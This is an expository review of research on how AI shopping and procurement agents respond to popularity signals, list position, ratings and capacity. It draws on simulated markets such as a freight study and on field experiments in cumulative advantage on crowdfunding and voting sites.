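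The table gives the premium, in percent, for four claims about headphones. Jev is a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer.

| Sentence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
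| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 13.4 | 2.0 |
| "#1 best-selling model", over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 15.1 | 15.4 |

The audit shows that agents respond to bold claims of popularity, but not how their response grows with popularity itself, because the wording of the claims changes along with the number of customers. Influence jumps between 1,000 and 10,000 customers, but the phrase "best-selling" appears only in the two stronger claims and may account for most of that jump.

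Other kinds of sentence also worked. For GPT-4o, "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8 percent on headphones and almost nothing on a coffee machine. The statement that nine out of ten buyers keep a product was worth 22.3 percent against a rival whose description gave the same fact as one in ten buyers returning it. A warning that only a few were left was worth 1.6 percent, even though GPT-4o chose the product with that warning in 95 percent of trials when prices were equal.

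When two suppliers are otherwise identical, a cue that barely matters to the agent can decide nearly every order. GPT-4o chose the product with an extra neutral, factual sentence in about 100 percent of trials at equal prices, but stopped choosing it when it cost roughly 2 percent more. A weak popularity signal might likewise produce the extreme herding of the packing-tape example, but a rival could end it with a small discount. The rival would need a considerably larger discount to overcome a strong bestseller claim.

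Position had much the same effect. With identical products, equal prices and no added sentence, every model nearly always chose the product listed first. For the price-sensitive models, though, the first place was worth at most 3.2 percent. If agents break ties this way, the first order in a new market goes to whichever supplier the platform lists first, not to a random one, and a rerun with the same list would probably have the same winner.

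The premiums are small compared with those in the mock shop, where doubling the number of reviews was worth between 17 and 37 percent of the price. This is probably mainly because the ACES products really differed. An agent may well pay more for a lamp it rates as better, whereas GPT-4o almost never paid 10 percent more for an identical pair of headphones. Premiums are also hard to compare across models, because a model that ignores prices will accept any premium. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the product with the strong claims at more than twice the price, but it also picked the more expensive of two identical products about half the time.

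Buecheler and colleagues used only six pairs of products in each category, and GPT-4o's premium for the 10,000-customer claim varied from 10 percent to more than 26 percent across pairs. Rephrasing the instructions changed some premiums by up to 8 percentage points. The rough ranking of the cues is therefore more reliable than the exact size of each premium.

### Sellers of the same product on Amazon

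Often an agent has already chosen a product and only needs to choose a seller. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani et al., 2026) tested this choice with real offers from Amazon, where several sellers may compete to deliver the same item. The agent saw details such as each seller's price, delivery time and rating. Few of these sellers are well known, so brand reputation should have had little effect.

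Without further guidance, GPT-4.1 nano tended to choose sellers with high ratings, and it picked the cheapest offer 48 percent of the time. When the prompt asked for low cost, that rose to 70 percent. When the prompt asked for speed, the model chose the fastest seller 69 percent of the time, up from 54 percent. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B weighted price more heavily than the other models did, and Mistral NeMo gave more weight to ratings and customer feedback.

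However, Khan and colleagues changed only the prompt and left the offers as they were on Amazon. A seller with a high rating may also have been cheap or fast, so the results do not isolate the effect of the rating, let alone the number of reviews. They do show that a buyer's instructions can change how much a seller's record affects the agent's choice. A firm that tells its agent to buy the cheapest acceptable offer weakens any feedback that depends on ratings.

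The same researchers varied a popularity number more directly by showing models pairs of news stories with the same content and describing each source only by a credential, such as its number of followers on X. Some models favoured the source with more followers, and others the one with fewer. GPT-4.1 mini seemed to favour fewer when asked about the sources directly but more when it had to pick a story. An agent that favours sources with fewer followers would dampen cumulative advantage, so researchers need to check the direction of the effect for each model and task.

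### Interchangeable software tools

Software offers a cleaner test of equal suppliers. Many companies sell access to a weather forecast or a translation service through an API, an interface that an agent can call directly. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used ten groups of five such services. All five in a group could answer the same 100 requests, so an unbiased agent would use each about 20 percent of the time. The researchers ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each service came first once.

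They measured bias by the share of calls that would have to move to a different service to make the split even:

δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Here Pᵢ is the share of calls that service i received and K is the number of services. With five services, δ runs from 0 to 0.8. Blankenstein and colleagues calculated δ once for the services and once for the positions in the list.

Averaged over the ten groups, the bias toward particular services ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a single service received all the extra calls, a bias of 0.37 would give it 57 percent of all calls. The bias toward particular positions in the list varied more, from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2. When a model clearly favoured one service, list order had little effect on its choices; otherwise, it tended to choose services near the top.

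Most of the models had similar favourites. This similarity reflects shared preference, since no agent saw what any other had chosen and the listings gave no usage counts. The best predictor of a service's success was how closely its description matched the wording of the request, and small changes to the description could redirect calls. The tests varied only order and wording, not popularity.

One part of the study does bear on popularity, through its effect on training data. The researchers further trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text filled with details of a single service. The model then favoured that service's provider more strongly. This is consistent with the slow feedback through training data, but the text was deliberately saturated with one service, and a popular tool's usual lead over its rivals is far smaller.

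Records of what coding agents recommend suggest that being well known is not enough to make a product an agent's first choice. The website Amplifying logged the choices of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Express, a widely used framework for web servers, was its main choice in none of 119 cases, and the equally familiar Redux in none of 88. Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) surveyed product recommendations by seven configurations of recent models in September. The package manager npm came up in all 42 answers on its category but was never the first choice. Every model's first choice was a rival, pnpm.

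The agents clearly knew the older tools, so those tools were not obscure in the training text. The models may have absorbed the opinions of programmers who recommend something newer, or they may have judged the alternatives to be better. Neither survey can show which explanation is right, because neither varied anything about the tools.

Tests of single agents show how far agreement can go without feedback. Latent Space reports that in 28 of 161 product categories, every model it surveyed had the same first choice. The models differed more in categories where their makers sold products of their own. Claude models tended to recommend Claude Code, and OpenAI's models tended to recommend its rival, Codex. Agreement can also change abruptly from one model to another. According to Amplifying, when Claude Code chose among JavaScript database libraries of the same type, it picked Drizzle 21 percent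 of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 100 percent of the time on Opus 4.6.

### Learning from its own orders

A buyer's own order history records how past orders turned out, so an agent can use it to learn which supplier is better. To do that, it must sometimes order from the supplier that looks worse. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, by analogy with a gambler trying to find out which of several slot machines pays best.

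An agent might have 50 tasks to delegate, one after another, to either of two peers. One peer succeeds with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.5, but the agent knows neither figure. It may commit early to one peer, possibly the worse one.

Fifty tasks are too few to tell 0.6 from 0.5 reliably, so ending up with the worse peer does not by itself prove that the agent explored badly. Suppose an agent tries each peer five times and then stays with whichever has done better, tossing a coin if they tie. It will choose the worse peer in 38 percent of runs. If it split all 50 tasks evenly between the peers, the worse one would still look better about 24 percent of the time. To be right in 95 percent of cases, it would need more than 130 trials of each. Giving the rejected peer very few trials would be a clearer sign of weak exploration.

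Committing early also reduces the agent's expected successes only slightly. It can expect 30 successes if it always uses the better peer and 25 if it always uses the worse one. Choosing at random would bring 27.5, trying each peer once before committing would bring 27.7, and trying each five times would bring 28.0. Such a short series of tasks therefore gives the agent hardly any reason to test the peers for longer, but a peer that it drops after one failure gets none of the remaining tasks.

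The effect of early commitment on a market depends on whose experience each agent uses. Suppose 1,000 firms each try both peers once and then stay with the one that did better, again tossing a coin if they are level. If every agent relies on its own history, 55 percent of the firms settle on the better peer and 45 percent on the worse one, and a rerun would look the same. If instead only the first firm tries both peers and the others copy its choice, every firm chooses the same peer, and in 45 percent of reruns it is the worse one. A test of a single agent would give the same results in both cases.

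### From one choice to a market

An agent's preference adds to cumulative advantage only if it favours something that grows with past orders, such as review counts or truthful bestseller claims. A preference for the first row or a well-written title on its own favours the same supplier in every rerun, because neither depends on past orders. But if the platform ranks suppliers by sales, a preference for the first row also adds to cumulative advantage.

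The coefficients from the mock shop allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. The table covers two cases, each with two equally attractive suppliers. In the first, the platform gives the badge to whichever supplier has more reviews. In the second, it also places that supplier in the first row while its rival stays in the second row. The table shows the share that the leader would eventually hold in each case.

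| Model | Exponent r for review counts | Review counts alone | Leader also gets the badge | Leader gets the badge and the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 50% | 86% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 50% | 96% | over 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 50% | 98% | 99% |

With the badge, either supplier could become the leader, and early luck would decide which. Lock-in can therefore occur even with an exponent below 1 if a platform's other signals also follow sales. These shares are only illustrative, because they assume that agents respond to a hundredfold difference in reviews as they did to a threefold one.

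A fixed preference can also affect choices after it is gone. Suppose one model's preference for a certain style of description sends 80 percent of orders to supplier A, which collects 8,000 reviews while its equally good rival collects 2,000. Then an update removes the preference. An agent with GPT-4.1's response to review counts would still choose A 74 percent of the time, and one with Claude Sonnet 4's response would do so 64 percent of the time. The lead that A gained from a shared preference would continue through cumulative advantage, although this advantage would slowly fade unless a badge or a better position sustained it.

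In each of these tests, the researchers also chose which suppliers the agent saw, whereas a real search engine may leave out those with few sales. The suppliers in the tests could not react either. A real seller without the badge could try to win orders back by cutting its price, but estimates from the mock shop put the discount needed to offset the badge at 39 percent with GPT-4.1 and 58 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Few sellers could afford that for long enough to build up a record of their own.

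## Simulated markets with prices, capacity and reputations

The song markets and the tests of single agents left out suppliers' reactions, such as price changes and refused orders, so they may overstate how far an early lead can grow. Several research teams have built simulated markets that include some of these reactions, usually with records that build up from the agents' own choices. The most detailed one simulates road freight.

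### A month of freight

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 30 days of trade between 50 shippers, which have goods to move, and 20 carriers, which move them by truck. Every day, each shipper had one load of 5 to 30 tons, and an AI agent acting for the shipper named three carriers in order of preference. The platform offered the load to the first carrier, then to the second if the first was full, and then to the third. If all three were full, the load stayed where it was and the shipper bore the cost of the delay.

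Together the carriers could move 1.3 times an average day's freight, but each had room for only 27 to 70 tons, or about two to four average loads. Prices responded to demand every day:

new price = old price × [1 + 0.1 × (pressure − 1)]

A carrier's pressure is the tonnage shippers offered it that day, including what it turned away, divided by its capacity. A carrier with room for 50 tons that is offered 550 has a pressure of 11, so its price doubles overnight. A half-empty carrier cuts its price by 5 percent. Prices started between 0.3 and 0.9 per ton per unit of distance and could not rise above 1.5.

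After each delivery, the shipper left a review. The chance of a positive review depended on the carrier's true reliability, which the agents normally couldn't see. They saw the average rating and the number of reviews. In one market, a few carriers started with up to 180 reviews and four started with none, which could have created a cold start problem. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and each had a fixed priority, such as low cost or reliability. The main results come from GPT agents that could see all 20 carriers.

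On the first day, the three most requested carriers received 79 percent of first choices on average. The most requested carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. By the last five days, the top three's share had fallen to about 42 percent, measured from a running record that gave less weight to older choices. If agents had chosen at random, the top three's share would have been 18 percent.

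In one run, the favourite's share of first choices fell from 74 to about 12 percent, and its price reached the ceiling within 13 days. Some shippers turned to cheap carriers with few or no reviews. One of these had a true reliability of 0.90 but a displayed rating of 0.25, because one of its first four reviews was positive. Greedy buyers who knew a better-rated rival would never have chosen it again, but in this run it carried 81 loads and finished the month with a rating of 0.84. The cold start problem documented among human workers did not shut out newcomers in this market.

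This correction raised the average price shippers paid from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved their surplus, which is what a delivery is worth to them minus its price.

All these shares describe which carriers the agents asked first. The freight that moved was always spread more evenly, because no three carriers together had room for more than about 26 percent of an average day's tonnage. A carrier that received 37 requests had to refuse most of them.

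### Refusals and rising prices

Two forces worked against the early favourite. It refused loads, which then went to the agents' second and third choices, and it became expensive.

Ezaki and colleagues slowed the price response to separate the effect of prices from that of refusals. On the second day, the favourite's share of first choices dropped to 23 percent at the normal speed, 30 percent at half the speed and 41 percent at a fifth of the speed. But by day 30 it stood at 15 to 17 percent in all three cases. Carriers that had started without ratings carried 196 loads at the normal speed and 160 at the slowest. The researchers conclude that refusals dispersed the demand and that prices affected only how quickly this happened.

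The first half of that conclusion is slightly overstated. Refusals clearly gave newcomers some of their trials. But even at the slowest speed, a carrier with a pressure of 11 raises its price by 20 percent a day, which would triple it in about six days if the pressure lasted. Price changes therefore had enough time to have an effect within the month. Only a run with fixed prices could show the effect of refusals alone, and the study did not include one.

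Neither force always worked. In one run, a single carrier still attracted 58 to 68 percent of the first choices of shippers whose priority was reliability, capacity or specialty, while four carriers ended the month with none. Shippers who put cost first avoided that carrier completely. The price ceiling may partly explain the concentration, since the carrier's price could not rise above 1.5 to deter more shippers.

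In a more typical run, shippers who put reliability first paid 1.48 on average for deliveries that were worth 1.2 to them. They got nothing extra for it, because a carrier's reliability in this simulation affected only its reviews, not whether a load arrived.

### Shared preference more than early luck

Orders were already concentrated on the first day because the agents shared a preference. Feedback among them cannot have been the cause, since none of them had ordered anything yet. GPT, Claude and Gemini agents all had the same favourite in markets with the same carriers. In one market, this was the cheapest of the established carriers with high reliability. It remained the favourite when the display showed true reliability instead of ratings, so its initial reviews were not the reason agents preferred it.

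Some of this agreement comes from the design, because all 50 agents used the same prompt apart from their priority. Real firms would write their own prompts, so Ezaki and colleagues describe the first-day result as an upper bound.

There is little sign that feedback drove concentration later in the month. When the researchers froze all ratings at their starting values, so that new orders could not improve a carrier's rating, final concentration averaged 0.43, compared with 0.46 with live ratings. It also averaged 0.46 when true reliability was displayed. (Each average covers ten runs, and the 0.42 above comes from five of the ten runs with live ratings.) A difference smaller than about 0.1 could have gone undetected, but a strong feedback loop through ratings should have been visible.

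The researchers also replaced the AI agents with simple rules. One rule, much like the Pólya urn, chose each carrier with a probability proportional to one plus its recent record. Over a month, its results stayed close to those of random choice. Another rule scored carriers with a fixed formula that was the same for all shippers. It concentrated demand strongly, so common tastes were enough to produce that effect in this market.

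Final concentration still differed widely between runs, from about 0.31 to 0.69. The freight simulation drew ten sets of carriers, each with its own prices, capacities and reliabilities, and used the same ten sets for all three rating displays. Only some sets contained an obvious favourite. The researchers attribute 76 percent of the variation in concentration to differences between the sets. The other 24 percent combines the effect of the display with chance. The unpredictability of the song markets had a different source, because the same 48 songs competed in every rerun.

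That 24 percent concerns how concentrated the market became, not which carriers led, so it does not measure path dependence either. Doing so would take several runs with the same carriers and the same display, which Ezaki and colleagues name as a direct extension of their work.

The simulation also can't show whether ratings help buyers correct a mistake. Carriers with the same free capacity delivered equally dependably, whatever their ratings. An agent could therefore never learn from a failed delivery that the favourite was overrated, and one bad delivery could not drive the agent away from a good newcomer.

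### Longer lists, more concentration

A platform decides how many suppliers each agent sees. Ezaki and colleagues varied this number from 3 to 20 and drew a fresh random list for every load. The table compares the GPT agents' final concentration with a calculation in which the agents keep their first-day preferences and neither prices nor capacity respond.

| Carriers on each list | Top-three share at the end of the month | Top-three share with first-day preferences and no market response |
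|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 to 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.26 to 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.26 to 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

Short lists limit concentration because they prevent the agents from all choosing the same carrier. With three carriers on each list, any given carrier appears on only 15 percent of the lists. When the favourite was listed, agents were less likely to choose it from longer lists. They chose it 57 percent of the time from lists of three and 14 percent of the time from lists of 20.

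The researchers think this overlap between lists largely explains the shape of the rise. The table only partly supports this explanation, because most of the calculated increase happens between 3 and 10 carriers, where concentration in the simulated market hardly changed. Perhaps refusals and rising prices could spread the favourite's demand to other carriers when at most half of the agents saw the favourite, but could not fully do so when most of them did.

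The model mattered too. Gemini agents reached 0.51 with the full list, while Claude agents stayed between 0.25 and 0.31 at every list length, even though both saw the same kind of lists and had the same favourite on the first day. It is unclear why Claude agents spread their choices more widely.

Short lists do not always help small suppliers. They spread demand in this market because the platform filled them at random, which gave every carrier the same chance to appear. If a marketplace showed every agent the ten best-selling carriers instead, the other ten would get no orders. Since every market had 20 carriers, it is also unknown whether the effect depends on listing ten carriers or on listing half of them.

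### What changing the display did

Ezaki and colleagues then tested four changes to the market with full lists, one at a time, in five runs each. Final concentration averaged 0.46 without any change.

| Change | Difference in final top-three share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Show each carrier's remaining capacity | −0.17 | −0.23 to −0.12 |
| Keep the list in a fixed order | −0.04 | −0.11 to 0.03 |
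| Show a popularity score | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 |
| Mix GPT, Claude and Gemini agents | −0.05 | – |

Only the display of remaining capacity had a clear effect. The platform updated the figure during the day, so an agent that ordered late could see that the favourite was nearly full. Agents can infer what others have chosen from remaining capacity, as they can from a sales count, but low capacity also gives them a reason to go elsewhere. Choices therefore never became heavily concentrated. On the first day, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of first choices was 0.11, compared with 0.31 without the display.

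This drop is partly built into the measure, because an agent has little reason to ask first for a carrier it knows is full. The gains for shippers are better evidence that the display helped. Their surplus rose from 0.19 to 0.41, and failed deliveries almost disappeared. The combined surplus of shippers and carriers rose from 0.63 to 0.76, so the shippers' gain was not just a transfer from carriers.

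Concentration fell only slightly when models were mixed, to 0.41 on average, presumably because all three had the same initial favourite. With only five runs, the drop could be chance or a modest real effect.

The experiment tested list order by removing the shuffling that had been applied to the agents' lists from the start. Concentration did not clearly change, so shuffling apparently had little effect. In the mock shop, however, a better position could double a product's chance of a sale. The carriers differed greatly in price, rating and size, and most agents had instructions to prioritize one attribute, so fewer choices were close enough for position to decide.

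### Why a popularity score changed so little

Agents in the freight market had very different information from agents in the song experiment with 13 models, which may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. Visible counts changed every model's choices in the song experiment, where the count was nearly the only thing an agent could use to decide which lyrics to read. A freight agent saw each carrier's price, rating, capacity and specialty, and had a stated priority for weighing them.

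The freight agents also had a popularity signal from the beginning, because their prompt included lines such as a rating of 0.42 "based on 74 rated shipments". The experiment therefore compared a market with one popularity signal to a market with two. The version that showed true reliability is better evidence that the counts mattered little, because it left out the review counts and the market became just as concentrated.

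Limited capacity would also have weakened the new score, which counted recent transactions. A favourite that gets 37 requests in a day but completes only three or four has about as many transactions as any other full carrier, so its score doesn't reflect how much more demand it has. Songs had no such limit, so a leading song could collect hundreds more recommendations.

Choosing the popular supplier also became more expensive. Estimates from the mock shop imply that a supplier whose price triples would need about 11 times as many reviews to keep its share of GPT-4.1's orders, and about 70 times as many for Claude Sonnet 4's. These figures extrapolate well beyond the prices in that shop, but a carrier that completes a few loads a day could hardly build such a lead in a month.

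Five runs are too few to rule out a small effect in either direction, and a measure of concentration would not show whether the score changed which carrier led. The null result is therefore most relevant to markets where buyers have plenty of other information and the leading supplier soon reaches capacity. A marketplace for nearly identical packing tapes, with ample stock and steady prices, is more like the song experiment.

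### Suppliers that can take many jobs at once

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a job platform called AI-Work, where the suppliers are AI agents. An agent can work on several jobs at once by running many copies of itself.

In each round, the agents either bid for jobs or train to improve a skill. A fixed formula on the platform then chooses among the bidders:

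score = reputation^0.6 × (budget / bid)^0.4

Each job has a posted budget, so a lower bid raises an agent's score. If two agents bid the same amount and one has twice the other's reputation, its score is about 1.5 times as high. The other would have to offer a discount of roughly 65 percent to catch up. Agents also build reputation through the jobs they win, which helps them win more.

In a test of concentration with workers that acted at random, the Gini coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types. Raising the number of jobs a worker could take at once from one to eight increased inequality sharply when there were few job types, because workers with the best reputations could accept every job they were able to win. Inequality rose much less when there were many types. Workers had a separate reputation for each type of work, so a leader in coding had no advantage in writing,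 and different workers could lead in different niches.

Niches may not explain the full drop from 0.70 to 0.24. The default settings list four jobs for each type. If that setting applied here, 64 types also brought 64 times as many jobs, and the extra work would reduce inequality even without niches. AI-Work also makes it easier for unlucky suppliers to recover than most marketplaces do. By default, a worker that fails to win a job receives a test that updates its public reputation, so it can improve its record without an order. This part of the study fixed both the workers' random behaviour and the scoring formula in advance, so it does not measure how strongly an AI buyer would respond to reputation.

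When language models played the workers, each with capacity for three jobs, a good reputation did not guarantee success. GPT-OSS-120B earned the largest share, 15 percent, with winning bids that averaged 55 percent of the posted budget. A simple program that always sought the best-paid jobs had almost the same average reputation but earned 5 percent. The formula rewards low bids, so a supplier can make up for a weaker record by bidding low.

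In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used language models as buyers too. Four GPT-5.1 sellers competed for four GPT-5.1 buyers over 16 rounds, and any seller could serve all four. The product was an expert service, like a car repair, where buyers can't easily tell whether they got what they needed. Sellers with at least one customer had about three on average, compared with about 1.5 in an earlier experiment with human players and nearly the same rules.

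The market had no public ratings, so a shared record of past sales cannot explain this concentration. Buyers mostly chose low prices, which often led them to dishonest sellers. The averages show that prices spread demand across sellers only if they rise with popularity. In the freight market, the most popular supplier automatically became more expensive. In this market, a seller could stay cheap and keep nearly all the buyers because it never ran out of capacity. The averages do not show whether the same seller led in every round.

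### Repeat partners and first offers

Records can also lead agents to trade with the same partners again without concentrating the whole market. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) created a market where 25 agents from five model families traded work such as coding and data analysis. Every agent could both order work and carry it out. Buyers chose among sealed bids based on the price, the proposal and the bidder's record. They guaranteed half of the agreed price and decided after delivery how much of the rest to pay. A bidder's record showed how fully earlier buyers had paid it.

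Over 24 rounds, trade spread across more pairs of agents and became less concentrated, but the agents still formed lasting relationships. Pairs in which each side hired the other were far more common than the roughly 8 percent expected if agents had traded at random.

It is hard to say why concentration fell, because the experiment had no comparison market that hid the records. Two of the market's rules may have contributed. Pay for unclaimed tasks rose until someone took them, and every six rounds the simulation replaced the poorest agent with a copy of the richest, which could take some of the original's trade. Some contractors also entered the next round with worse records than they deserved, because buyers underpaid for 14 percent of the work that met an objective standard.

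Liu and colleagues then let the agents see which model family each potential partner belonged to. Trade between families fell sharply, although 20 of every agent's 24 possible partners came from other families. This change had the largest effect of any they tested, and neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved as expected. The agents preferred partners from their own family, much as some models in the single-agent tests recommended their makers' products. With five families of equal size, this preference divided the market. If most buyers ran on a single model, the same preference would instead concentrate orders on suppliers that used that model.

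*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for one of the offers they received. Every model strongly preferred the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time. In one of the mildest cases, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. A business's place in the search results made little difference to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

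Taking the first offer does no harm if the offers are equally good, but in the full simulation they were not. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor offers that arrived early.

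This market kept no history of past sales, so it contained no cumulative advantage. A preference for fast replies would add to cumulative advantage only if success made a supplier faster. A restaurant owner who answers messages personally would probably reply more slowly when the dining room is full, and so lose some customers. But a business that replies through an AI agent can answer a thousand customers as quickly as one, and it can spend its earnings on an even faster system.

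Bansal and colleagues also gave some businesses invented popularity claims, such as 50,000 satisfied customers and a first-place ranking in the city. The claims had little effect on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, directed more payments to businesses that made them. A false claim can therefore give a supplier its first orders, and in a market that keeps a history of orders, those would become part of a genuine record.

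A record of outcomes can also reduce an undeserved lead. In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026), a user's agent asks several shopping platforms for a recommendation, and each platform proposes one product with an explanation. Explanations that mentioned only a product's strengths took 73 to 78 percent of the top places in the agent's ranking. That share fell to between 36 and 41 percent once the agent compared the platforms' earlier behaviour with users' later feedback. Users also became more likely to buy the product that met their need.

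### Software has no full trucks

Orders in the freight market spread across carriers because trucks fill up. A free software package has no such limit. If 37 of 50 coding agents choose the same package, all 37 get it and the price stays at zero. No agent has to turn to its second choice, so a newcomer gets no overflow from the leader. In freight, carriers refused some orders on the first day, but coding agents could keep acting on a shared preference indefinitely. Each installation would add to the package's download count and could, more slowly, add to later models' training data.

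This argument rests on analogy and indirect evidence. AI-Work showed that inequality rises when suppliers can take more jobs, but its buyers followed a formula. Erlei and Meub used language models as buyers but gave them no public record to respond to. A direct test would give every carrier in the freight market enough trucks for all 50 loads, hold prices constant, and run the same carriers many times, sometimes with sales counts shown and sometimes with them hidden.

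Some software suppliers face limits similar to those of freight carriers. A translation service that runs on its owner's servers can slow down or refuse requests when too many arrive, and a company with many dependent customers may raise its prices. Volunteers who maintain a popular package can fall behind on repairs. But these limits usually take effect at a much larger scale than the capacity of a truck. A service that doubles its customers can often rent more servers within minutes, while a carrier needs another truck and driver.

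Over longer periods, freight may also lose some of its protection against cumulative advantage. The simulated carriers could not expand, and none went out of business. A real carrier that charges the highest price in the market for months can afford to buy more trucks and turn away fewer customers. Its rivals depend on those customers, and those with too few orders may close before they build a record of their own.

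## Field experiments in working markets

Researchers can't reset a working marketplace to zero sales and run it again, but they can give some new suppliers a little success at random and see what it leads to. They toss a coin for each supplier to decide whether it gets an unearned order, rating or donation. Because the assignment is random, the two groups are equally good on average. The researchers then compare how much success each group gets from everybody else, excluding their own gifts. If the group that received them does better by more than chance would explain, the gifts must be the cause.

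### Gifts on four websites

Van de Rijt, Kang, Restivo and Patil (2014) used this design on four websites, in a study that Healy (2014) summarizes at length. They donated money to new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They rated some reviews "very helpful" on Epinions, which paid people for product reviews that readers found useful. They also gave awards to Wikipedia editors and added signatures to petitions on Change.org.

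| Website | Sample | Random gift | Later success without the gift | Later success with the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | 200 new projects | A donation worth a percentage of the goal | 39% found a donor; 1.11 donations on average | 70% found another donor; 2.49 donations on average |
| Epinions | 305 new reviews | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings after 14 days | 14.9 further positive ratings |
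| Wikipedia | 521 editors | An award | Fewer awards from other editors | More awards from other editors |
| Change.org | 200 new petitions | A dozen signatures | Slightly fewer signatures | Slightly more, possibly by chance |

The researchers had judged all the Epinions reviews to be very helpful, and the Wikipedia editors all belonged to the most productive 1 percent. The gifts on those two sites therefore went to people who deserved some recognition, so the results don't show what the same gift would do for poor work.

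The petition result was unclear, so van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) repeated the petition experiment with 400 petitions that differed only in controlled ways. The more signatures a petition received from the researchers, the more it attracted from other people, but the effect was small. Perhaps other people's signatures matter less because signing is free and most signers already agree with the cause. A firm trying a new supplier is more like a Kickstarter donor, who pays in advance for something that may never arrive.

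A further Kickstarter test gave projects nothing, one donation of 1 percent of their goal, or four such donations from separate donors. In these groups, 32, 74 and 87 percent of projects, respectively, then attracted at least one other donor. The difference between one donation and four was small enough to be due to chance. Yong (2014), in *On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success*, reports a similar result from Epinions, where four favourable ratings helped a reviewer little more than one did.

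The Kickstarter percentages may understate the effect of the larger gift because they can't rise above 100. The increase from 74 percent with one donation to 87 percent with four halved the share of projects that attracted no further donors. A rough correction is to estimate the donor arrival rate behind each percentage. If all projects in a group attract their next donor at the same steady rate, that rate is −ln(1 − p), where p is the share of projects that attracted one. This gives 0.39 without a gift, 1.35 with one donation and 2.04 with four. The first donation multiplied the rate by about 3.5, and giving four donations instead of one multiplied it by a further 1.5.

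In the power rule from the mathematical models, a 1.5-fold response to a fourfold record means an exponent r of about 0.3. This is below 1, the threshold at which one supplier starts to take everything, and below the 0.42 to 0.74 found for AI agents' response to review counts in the mock shop. The true figure for Kickstarter is probably higher than 0.3, because the calculation ignores differences in projects' appeal. The step from zero to one donation had a much larger effect than the fourfold increase and is easier to interpret. It could not be measured in the mock shop because the products there already had reviews.

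Van de Rijt and his co-authors concluded that cumulative advantage alone may not produce extreme inequality among people of similar merit. They also thought that manipulation would mainly help people who could not otherwise achieve any success. A new seller would therefore gain more from its first order, whether real or fake, than an established seller would from its thousandth.

### A single vote

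In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran a five-month experiment on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. They randomly assigned each of 101,281 comments to start with an extra up-vote, an extra down-vote or neither.

According to MIT News, an extra up-vote made the next reader 32 percent more likely to vote a comment up and raised the comment's final score by 25 percent on average. A down-vote attracted more down-votes, but also up-votes from readers who seemed to be correcting it, and the two effects cancelled out. Up-votes raised final scores in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news, so a single estimate of how strongly people follow the crowd may not hold even within one website.

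An extra vote could raise later scores without changing anyone's opinion if it only encouraged readers who were already favourable to vote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team tested this by following the same users over time. The extra votes brought in more voters, but the team found little evidence that these were a different type of person and concluded that at least part of the effect came from changed opinions.

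Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, asked in a comment on the study whether the asymmetry between up-votes and down-votes was peculiar to that site. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) provides some evidence that it was. Glenski and Weninger cast random votes on 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments on Reddit, after a delay of up to an hour. An up-vote raised a post's final score by 11 percent on average and its chance of reaching at least 2,000 points by 25 percent. A down-vote lowered the final score by 5 percent for posts and 37 percent for comments, so readers did not fully offset it.

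The two sites' page layouts may explain the difference. The earlier site listed comments by time, so an extra vote changed a comment's displayed score but not its position. Reddit ranks comments by score and by default shows only the top 200 on a post. A down-voted comment moves down the page, where fewer readers see it and can correct the vote. In a marketplace that ranks suppliers by rating, an undeserved bad rating at the start could be hard to undo for the same reason. But neither experiment varied the layout, and the sites also differed in other ways.

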